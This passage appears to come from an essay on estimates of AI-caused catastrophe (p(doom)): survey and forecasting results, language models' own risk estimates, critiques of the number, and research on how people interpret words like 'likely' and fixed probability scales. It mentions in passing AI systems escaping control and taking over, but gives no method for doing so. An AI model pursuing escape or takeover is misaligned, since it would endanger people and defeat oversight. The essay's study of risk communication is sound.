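Narayanan and Kapoor also think the guesses are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who expect it to end the world are more likely to work on AI safety, where a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, a figure that reflects who was at the meeting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might guess too low,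 because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. This may be a fair rule for politics, but a list of biases in one direction can't show that the estimates are too high overall.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) dismisses the essay as a misunderstanding of elementary Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. That is unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept such probabilities and object only that the AI estimates have too little justification. A better objection is that governments often act on judgments with no good reference class and no theory. A defence minister judging whether a neighbour will invade has a few vaguely similar cases and the opinions of analysts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that she still has much more to go on than someone forecasting extinction by AI, and they would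 be right. But the difference is one of degree, which is a reason to trust the AI estimates less and a weaker reason to ignore them.

### Why one event can't test a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she says they will. If she gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days, it should rain on about 100 of them. One wet day doesn't prove her wrong, because she said it might rain.

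Suppose that Ann gives a 1% chance of human extinction by 2036, Ben gives 10% and Carl gives 95%. Only survival could test these forecasts, because extinction would leave nobody to check them. Ann gives survival a 99% chance, Ben 90% and Carl 5%, so survival is 18 times as probable on Ben's view as on Carl's, but only 1.1 times as probable on Ann's view as on Ben's. Surviving to 2036 would therefore be strong evidence against a near-certain, dated forecast like Carl's, but it would hardly distinguish 1% from 10%. That difference matters because many of the policies people argue about are justified at 10% and not at 1%.

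Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record on other questions would be weak evidence of how well Ann and Ben forecast rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. That error matters greatly to anyone deciding what to do about a disaster, but it barely changes her average score, because most questions aren't about rare events. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, they would need about a hundred million questions before we could be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. That figure is for the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. For the Brier score, which is the squared difference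 between the forecast and the outcome, they would need about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which questions they get affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score, and around 1,000 if every question were about something with a true chance below 1%. A thousand rare events is still far more than most people ever forecast, but it isn't an absurd number, especially for a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a harder problem with their example of an alien landing. If someone with a brilliant record of forecasting elections predicts a landing next year, we won't start preparing for it, because her skill with elections doesn't make her good at forecasting alien landings.

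### What the estimates are

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers' opinions in late 2023, contacting people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock works with, has run most of the other large exercises. They include a tournament in 2022, the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, and a set of forecasts by AI models, which the institute announced in September in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

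| Who answered | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050 | Median 0.3%; 2% |
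| AI models, autumn 2026 | AI killing about 10% of people | 2030; 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% |

Only the two groups in the tournament answered the same question. The researchers' question covers disempowerment and has no end date, both of which raise the estimate. The panel's question includes disasters that most people would survive, but leaves out a takeover in which nobody dies.

The researchers disagreed widely. Among the 1,321 who answered the question in the table, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean fell to about 14% when the question covered only the next 100 years. Critics have also worried that researchers with strong views about the risk were more likely to reply. The survey is also out of date, because the researchers answered it three years ago, before most of the progress that people are arguing about.

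The tournament's 169 participants had months to argue, and were paid for persuading each other as well as for accuracy. The superforecasters were called that because they had predicted other things well, mostly in politics and economics. Few people on either side changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters stayed at or below 1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people from the two camps. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

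By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later reached on three standard tests, while the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

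This pattern has continued. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Last summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, before the end of 2026. Some experts think the forecasters made one big mistake about the speed of progress, which looks like many mistakes because all the questions depend on it. Others suspect that the usual forecasting method, which starts from how often things have happened in the past and adjusts a little, works badly for AI.

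Underestimating progress could lead forecasters to underestimate danger, since the institute's panel thinks catastrophe is more likely if progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale in the table at 1% by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and at 2% and 10% by 2100. As a very rough calculation, if the superforecasters of 2022 all assumed slow progress, and a similar factor of five applied to them, their 0.38% would become about 2%, most of the way to the AI experts' 3%.

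The same panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster estimated 70%.

The word "catastrophe" can hide this difference in scale. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) announced that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI to be each more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years unless people acted on them. Each of those probabilities is over 30 times the panel's figure for 2030. But this study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as a catastrophe. A computer failure that caused $100 billion in losses would therefore qualify even if nobody died.

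### Medians, means and headlines

The 2023 survey can support either "researchers say 5%" or "researchers say 16%", depending on whether one uses the median or the mean. Suppose five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or average, is 16.2%, and the 65% answer accounts for four-fifths of it. Answers can be at most 5 points below a median of 5% but up to 95 points above it, so a few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median.

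Both figures are valid. The median is the answer of the researcher in the middle, and it would still be 5% if the most worried one went up to 99%. The mean is better for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right. Forecasters often average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives about 4% for these five answers. An honest choice of method can therefore quadruple the result.

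Headlines usually quote the median, and much of the press reported the survey's result as a 5% chance of human extinction, leaving out the disempowerment that the question also asked about. Campaigners who prefer the mean can say "one in six" just as truthfully. Journalists also choose which group to quote. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as near 3%. That figure was the AI experts' median, and the article doesn't mention the superforecasters, whose median was about an eighth as high.

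### What language models answer

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the psychologist Kauk (November 2026) questioned 241 language models from 33 developers. He gave them the survey question in the table above, word for word, and asked for a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He asked each model five times at each of its reasoning-length settings and averaged the answers.

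The models' median answer was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%. The two are so close because the answers varied little. Answers from the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a spread of about 12 points, compared with 70 points for the human researchers. The most likely cause given in 88% of the answers was loss of control over AI.

This agreement is much less impressive than the same agreement among 241 people who had each thought about the problem. The models learned from much the same text, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks several chatbots will therefore probably get the same opinion from each. Kauk thinks the 10% is plausibly an average of what people have written, adjusted by the companies' training, and he warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that humans don't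 have.

Two of Kauk's results fit this explanation less well. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical figure of 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive. When models reasoned for as long as they could, their best estimate barely changed, but the top of their range rose by 2.7 percentage points. Kauk raises the possibility that better models have more information about their own abilities, but he doesn't claim to have shown this, and price is a poor measure of ability.

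The AI forecasts in the table come from a different procedure, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, several leading models search the web, choose their own sources and submit probabilities with reasons. They forecast a narrower event with a deadline, so their answer of under 5% by 2050 doesn't contradict the 10%. Such systems now do as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody has shown they can do so over decades. When the institute tested them about a year ago, they were noticeably worse at the questions a government most wants answered, which are conditional questions about what would happen if somebody adopted a certain policy.

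### Worried people who dislike the number

Geoffrey Hinton's estimates are among those the press quotes most. In a recent BBC interview he called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable", and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, agrees with the second remark and points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, such as making conversation, getting attention or building a reputation.

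Harford also argues that an accurate number can be useless. He tells of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been correct, but the company hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. A government that knew for certain that p(doom) was 10% would be in a similar position. It should spend money on vaccines and on screening DNA orders if most of the risk came from terrorists using AI to design a virus, but the vaccines might not help at all if most of it came from systems that escape control.

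Isaac King thinks subjective probabilities make perfect sense, but in *Stop talking about p(doom)* he objects to using them in public. Most people, he writes, find it strange to put a number on a unique event, and strange to say that AI might kill everyone. Someone who hears both ideas together will be tempted to reject the second because of the first. Campaigners persuaded the public to take nuclear war and climate change seriously without teaching it probability theory. King would rather people practised using probabilities on harmless subjects ("60% I'll go to the party tonight") and told general audiences that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. He also fears that the term p(doom) has become a sign of which side someone is on, with supporters cheering when somebody powerful uses it and opponents learning to dismiss everyone who does.

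His readers raised two good objections. First, if you say only that AI is risky, people will answer that every technology is risky and we are still here, and it's hard to explain how AI differs without saying how large the risk is. Second, the belief itself may be what sets a speaker apart, since someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone will sound odd to many people however she puts it.

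Yudkowsky doesn't like the term "p(doom)" either, though some people associate it with him. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* collects his reasons. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, as in "if governments sign this treaty". He says that people with the same number can have very different ideas of how the world works, that most people have had no training in calibration, and that forcing a rough intuition into a percentage may distort it. He also complains that people use their p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

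Yudkowsky's question can reveal a disagreement that the number misses. Two people who both say 20% might find that one of them wants a worldwide ban and the other wants better testing. But several readers couldn't tell whose policy the question meant or how safe was safe enough. A policy might leave a 50% chance of extinction, or 10%, or 1%, and somebody has to say which of these counts as preventing it. One reader compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for the next fifty years. So Yudkowsky's question needs a probability too, although it uses it more usefully, to set how much risk a policy may leave.

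The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He said that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for such offhand numbers falsely implies that they matter more than they do. He is surely entitled to say this, and it would be a problem only if he recommended an expensive policy and still wouldn't say how likely he thought the disaster was.

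### Deciding without a number

The usual reply to all these critics is that we have to decide anyway. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) remarks that every decision contains an implicit forecast. For example, the pause in development in the previous section's table was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above 4%. A government that accepts the table's benefits and drawbacks but rejects the pause because nobody knows the chance is acting just like one that is sure the chance is below 4%.

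Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that help across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security might be an example, since it would be worth having even if no AI ever turned against us. This is sensible advice about security, but it doesn't settle what to do about the pause, which is worth having at some probabilities in the range and not at others. Rejecting every policy whose value depends on the probability is also a choice, and it will have terrible results if the high estimates are right.

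They go further and say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, who proposed the procedure for using action thresholds, objected in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

Their best defence is the principle that those who want to restrict other people's freedom must justify it with more than a guess. On this view, a government can reject the pause without believing the risk is below 4%, just as a court can acquit a man without believing he is innocent. But if AI companies had to show that their products were safe, as aircraft makers do, the lack of a reliable estimate would count against them. So the argument from ignorance depends on who has the burden of proof, and people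 can disagree about that even if they agree that every estimate of p(doom) is a guess.

The reply that we have to decide anyway has limits too. A minister deciding about the pause has to judge whether the chance is above or below 4%, but she doesn't have to choose between 9% and 12% or announce a figure. The need to decide is a good reason to compare the risk with a threshold, but a much weaker reason to ask people for their p(doom) in casual conversation.

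### What should come with the number

Most of these complaints are about bare numbers, so it helps to add information, and a range is the easiest to add. The writer who collected Yudkowsky's objections thinks most people should say something like "somewhere between X and Y", which is more honest than a single figure and still clearer than "probably not". Fixed scales of words are meant to do the same by giving each word a range. But a wide range needs a best guess as well. If Ruth says only "between 0.1% and 30%", one listener may take the ordinary midpoint, about 15%, while another, who thinks in multiples, may take the geometric midpoint, about 1.7%.

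People also mean different things when they give a range of probabilities. A speaker might mean the range of other reasonable people's estimates, or where her own estimate would probably end up if she spent another month on the question. The range can't describe how often the catastrophe happens, as a range for the chance of engine failure does, because the catastrophe will happen at most once.

Listeners need the range to judge how far to trust the number, even if they agree with it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two equal estimates can call for different decisions, depending on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Suppose that two risks both stand at 10%, and that a test next year will move the first to either 1% or 19% but provide no information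 about the second. If waiting is safe, it makes sense to wait for the test before paying for an expensive precaution against the first risk, but waiting would not improve the decision about the second.

Giving reasons for a number lets listeners check whether the speaker knows anything they don't. "10%, because the median forecaster said so" should not move someone who has already read the forecasts, but "10%, because I have watched our safety tests fail" might. Stating the assumptions matters most when the number depends on what people will do. It is best to give at least two probabilities, one for catastrophe if superintelligence is built soon with present methods and one for catastrophe with everything considered. Some readers who discussed Yudkowsky's objections warned that the first figure tends to get quoted as the second, so the speaker should probably give both in the same sentence.

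Ruth could do all of this in less than a minute. She might say, "I think there's about an 8% chance that AI kills everyone within thirty years, though I could talk myself into 2% or 25%. It would be nearer 20% if companies built superintelligence soon with current methods. I'm mostly worried that we can't tell whether a system has the goals we tried to give it. If somebody found a reliable way to check, I'd halve my figure." Her brother may think 8% is far too high, but he can now ask why she doesn't expect anyone to find such a check, which she may know something about.

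## How people read words such as "likely" and "unlikely"

Most people describe a risk less fully than Ruth does. They use a word such as "likely" and leave each listener to supply a number. Psychologists call such words and phrases verbal probabilities, and since the 1960s they have been asking people what numbers they associate with them.

Philosophers and linguists argue about whether "likely" starts at 50%, but ordinary readers' interpretations vary far more than that debate suggests. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how patients and other laypeople understand words about medical risks. In 24 of them, researchers asked participants to translate the words into numbers.

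| Word | Average reading | Range of averages across studies | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | Not available |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | Not available |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The average estimates rise in the expected order, but individual answers overlap almost completely. The most extreme answers, which come from only four studies, include 80% for "rare" and 20% for "very likely". A few of the people who gave such answers may have misread the question.

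Typical disagreements are smaller, but still large. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. Best guesses averaged 73% for "likely", with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 29% for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21 points. A reader who took "unlikely" to mean 8% and one who took it to mean 50% would thus each have been about one standard deviation from the average. Estimates varied this much even though some readers had the official definitions in front of them. Wintle and her colleagues suggest that people get less practice with "unlikely" because they notice events that happen more than events that don't.

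The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen writes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) that most speakers seem unaware of how widely their listeners differ in reading such words. He adds that speakers prefer to give words, while listeners prefer to get numbers. Andreadis and her colleagues compared the preferences of 12 groups, and in ten of them most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

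### Higher numbers for worse outcomes

The number a word brings to mind also depends on what the word describes. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when he used phrases such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. People gave the same phrase different numbers for different conditions. Weber and Hilton attributed the differences partly to how severe and how common people thought each condition was, but they also found strong effects that neither factor explained.

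People tend to read the same word as a higher number when the outcome is worse, which psychologists call the severity effect. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of how common the outcome is. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* that "possible" and stronger words suggest higher numbers for common events than for rare ones. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes a similar effect on memory. In one experiment, people learned the numerical chance of catching malaria on a trip, and those who thought the trip was to Calcutta later remembered a higher number than those who thought it was to Honolulu.

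Skin cancer is worse than warts but also rarer, so its severity should raise the probability people read into a word, while its rarity should lower it. Rarity may even have had the larger effect in the medical studies that Andreadis and her colleagues reviewed. People took a "rare" side effect to have a 10% chance if it was severe and 14% if it was mild, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

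Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, avoided this problem by varying how bad an event would be without varying how common it was. In one design of this kind, people read that a certain rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Some were told that the rise would make an island disappear, and others that high cliffs protected the island. The first group gave higher probability estimates, although both groups read the same forecast about the same sea. Harris and Corner found the severity effect in two studies about climate change and a third about nanotechnology and nuclear materials. An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite, which they attributed to its design.

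One explanation for the effect is that underestimating a serious risk usually does more harm than overestimating it, so it makes sense to err on the high side. A householder who underestimates the chance of a flood may drown, while overestimating it wastes an afternoon moving furniture upstairs. Another explanation is politeness. Teigen notes that a doctor may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when she thinks it probably is, and that patients often realise this and correct for it. That seems plausible for a diagnosis, but it doesn't explain the effect in statements about sea level, which aren't worded to spare anyone's feelings.

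Neither explanation requires vague words, and context also affects how people interpret numbers. *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* reports two studies in which people rated a chance such as 1 in 1,000 as larger if the hazard could cause a catastrophe. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber likewise found that context affected people's sense of certainty about an event even after they had read an expert's numerical forecast. Using a number makes the speaker's estimate clear, but context can still change how large it seems to listeners.

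The severity effect can influence speakers too. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) gave 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia a description of a storm's impact and its numerical probability, then asked them to choose a warning on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. Participants tended to choose a higher level of likelihood for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same probability, even though the grid let them show severity separately.

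In the main study, the pattern was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, whereas a pilot study had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. But when the researchers used each forecaster's own view of an impact's severity instead of the official categories, higher severity was associated with higher likelihood in all four countries.

If speakers choose stronger words for worse outcomes, and listeners read those words as higher numbers, the two exaggerations add up. Suppose a forecaster gives a flood a 20% chance. Because people might drown, he cautiously calls it "likely", though he would have called a shower with the same chance "possible". A woman who lives by the river is also cautious and takes "likely" to mean 80%, four times his estimate.

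It isn't obvious what this implies for claims about human extinction, because its extreme severity should raise the probabilities people assign to these words, while the fact that it has never happened should lower them.

### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can suggest the same probability and still lead people to opposite decisions. Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a woman who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all the people who read that there was "some possibility" that it would help would have advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. Both phrases suggest a probability of about 30–35%. Among people who were given a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

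Teigen and Brun call the difference directionality. "Some possibility" points towards the treatment working, and "quite uncertain" points towards it failing. A simple test is to ask people to finish a sentence. They usually complete "There's a chance she'll win, because..." with a reason she might win, such as her strong serve, and "It's uncertain that she'll win, because..." with her opponent's strengths. Directionality is separate from whether the outcome is good or bad. "A risk of death" points towards death, and "death is unlikely" points away from it.

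The phrase a speaker chooses can also reveal whether their estimate has risen or fallen. People tend to call a probability that has risen from 30% to 60% "probable", and one that has fallen from 90% to 60% "not certain". Someone whose estimate of AI catastrophe has just risen from 1% to 5% may therefore say there is a chance of it, while someone whose estimate has fallen from 20% to 5% may say it is unlikely. A listener would probably think they disagree, even though their estimates are now the same.

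This matters for climate science because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells its authors to describe low probabilities with negative phrases such as "unlikely". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) compared such phrases with positive ones in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, 481 British residents read forecasts about floods, temperature and sea level that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

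| Readers' responses | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Explained the forecast with a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to a sea-level rise that no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

Readers gave "unlikely" a slightly higher number but were more than twice as likely to take it as a sign of disagreement. The last row suggests a reason. People often use "unlikely" for things they don't expect to happen at all, so a scientist who uses it to describe a real projection may seem to be dismissing someone else's wild idea.

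Another of the experiments used the phrases in newspaper headlines. When a headline called a rise in temperature "unlikely", readers thought that fewer scientists would agree with the forecast, and that the evidence for it was weaker, than when the headline said there was "a small possibility" of a rise. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference in expected agreement was much smaller, and the difference in perceived evidence was not statistically significant. In an experiment that measured concern about forecasts from the IPCC, the negative wording did not make people less worried about climate change.

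Someone with an 8% credence in extinction from AI can honestly say either "there's a small chance that AI will kill everyone" or "it's unlikely that AI will kill everyone". If the results for climate also hold for AI, the second sentence will make more people suspect that there is little evidence for the danger. The effect may be weaker for AI, since Juanchich and her colleagues found that it was weaker when a forecast went beyond what readers already expected, and extinction goes well beyond what most people expect.

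Using a number doesn't quite avoid the problem. The researchers' probability of 10–33% drew attention to the event happening and suggested agreement among scientists, much as "a small probability" did. A speaker who switches from "unlikely" to "a 10% chance" to be more neutral should know that she is also turning the audience's attention towards the catastrophe, though she may well think it belongs there.

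### Avalanche forecasters and the word "likely"

People who warn skiers about avalanches have much the same difficulty as people who warn about AI, because an avalanche is deadly but not very probable on any one slope. European avalanche services rate the danger from "low" to "very high", and the official descriptions of these levels include phrases such as "triggering is likely".

In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 of Scotland's 24 professional avalanche forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "possible", "likely" or "very likely". Ten of the 19 put "likely" at 50 or fewer, and one put it at 8. The answers for "possible" ran from 2 to 50 and those for "very likely" from 28 to 90, so one forecaster's "possible" meant a higher probability than a colleague's "very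 likely", even though they write the same forecasts.

Ebert and his colleagues suggest that some forecasters regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high, and would think it wrong to call it "unlikely". The forecasters may also have known that the official description of the "high" danger level uses the word "likely". One published estimate puts the chance on a given slope at that level at no more than 10%.

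The wording of the question probably explains a good deal as well. Among skiers and climbers asked how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche, 54% also put "likely" at 50 or fewer, compared with only 18% of those asked for a percentage chance. The forecasters answered only the question about 100 slopes, so we can't tell how many of them would have given higher numbers in another format. Nineteen people are also too few to conclude that experts in deadly risks use "likely" for anything above 8%. But the study does show that "likely" can mean well under 50% to someone who uses the word professionally.

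The researchers also describe a dilemma for avalanche forecasters. Suppose a skier has a 10–20% chance of triggering an avalanche on a slope. The ordinary word for that probability is "unlikely", but it would be irresponsible to send her onto the slope with that word in mind. "Likely" might keep her off it but would mislead her about the probability. And if forecasters published realistic numbers, skiers might decide the risk on less dangerous days was small enough to ignore.

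Ebert and his colleagues suggest that forecasters could describe the snow instead of the probability, by saying that avalanches are "very easy to trigger". Or they could compare risks, by saying that the chance is up to ten times higher today than yesterday.

Someone worried about AI could use the first idea and say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. This gives listeners a reason for concern without claiming that catastrophe is likely, though it also hides how likely she thinks it is. Comparisons work less well for AI because listeners have no baseline from experience. Skiers told that a risk is "ten times higher" have some idea of the usual risk because they have crossed slopes on ordinary days. "The risk from AI has doubled since last year" would be alarming if the risk had gone from 10% to 20%, but much less so if it had gone from one in a million to two in a million.

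### Fixed scales

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they had meant, Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the report, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, having assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

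In a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent proposed giving each of a few phrases a numerical range and using no others. Many organisations have since published fixed scales of this kind. US intelligence analysts follow one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and the IPCC has its own.

A writer on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, has proposed that people who discuss the risks of AI adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in public. The writer argues that many people who disagree about these risks are honestly confused about what the experts are claiming, and that the IPCC's terms have survived thirty years of use in another bitter controversy. The terms would apply to claims, whereas Rob Bensinger's bands name groups of people.

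| Kent, 1964 | ICD 203 | IPCC, and the proposal for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| No phrase | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
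| No phrase | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The scales use different words for the same probability. A 60% chance is "likely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

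The scales require wording about AI that few worried people would be willing to use. Under ICD 203, someone who gives extinction a 10% chance would have to write that AI is "very unlikely" to kill everyone. Under Kent's scale, they would have to write that it will "almost certainly not" do so. Paul Christiano's 15% for a catastrophic loss of control within three years is "very unlikely" in one column and "unlikely" in another, and Kent's scale has no term for it. Christiano later called the risk of takeover in the same period "high".

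### Whether readers use the scales

A scale of probability words helps only if readers know what range each word stands for. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what the probability words meant. Readers came closer to the intended meanings when the range appeared next to the word than when they could consult the IPCC's table. In a later survey by Budescu and other colleagues, people clicked on the link to the table only one time in eight. In another, access to the table did not improve readers' best guesses, 19% of which fell within the intended range, compared with 21% when readers had no guidance. When the range was in the sentence, 30% did.

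Wintle and her colleagues ran a similar test with ICD 203, whose ranges don't overlap. They split 924 participants into four groups. One group saw only the words, one could click to open a table of the ranges, one could see the range by moving the mouse over the word, and one saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone gave a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of what the writer meant.

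The researchers then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, her range and the official 5–20% would share the 10 points from 5 to 15. Together the two ranges cover the 19 points from 1 to 20, so the overlap would be 10/19, or 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the official range |
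|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| A link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| The range on moving the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| The range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The figures of 66% and 32% measure how far readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones, not how many readers understood the words. The measure is rather harsh because it penalises precision. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–70% would score only 40% against the official 55–80%, though she had understood the word correctly. Judged by their best guesses, most readers got it right even without help.

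Still, the brackets clearly worked and the other two aids barely did. Only 47% of the people with a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Many readers of an open letter about AI would presumably also skip definitions placed in an appendix. A reader of the Alignment Forum proposal suggested putting the range in brackets after the word, which fits this evidence.

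In an experiment with NATO's scale, readers understood a numerical range on its own about as well as a range with a word attached. Keeping the words may still make it easier for some writers to give numbers. A Canadian intelligence unit used both from 2004 to 2011, in phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them.

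### Why scales fail near 0% and 100%

Fixed scales work worst for very low and very high probabilities, where many claims of doom lie. Readers tend to interpret extreme words as probabilities closer to the middle. Participants in Wintle's experiment assigned higher probabilities to "almost no chance" than those in ICD 203, and lower ones to "almost certainly".

The labels on European medicines show how large the error can be. The European Commission's guidelines use "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. According to Andreadis and her colleagues, laypeople take it to mean about 10%, at least a hundred times too high. They take "common", which officially means 1–10%, to mean about 59%. Someone who used "rare" in the official sense for a 0.05% chance of extinction would alarm an audience that took it to mean 10%.

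The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", also covers too much. It includes both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and a chance of one in a billion. A 0.38% chance would justify some fairly expensive precautions, while a one-in-a-billion chance would justify almost none. "Very unlikely" is also too broad, since it covers everything up to 10% and so doesn't show whether the chance is above the 4% threshold for a short pause in AI development.

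The difficulty at the top of the scale is similar. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival and someone who gives it a 0.01% chance can both call doom "virtually certain". The first thinks our chances are a hundred times better, which matters to anyone deciding whether it is worth trying to improve them.

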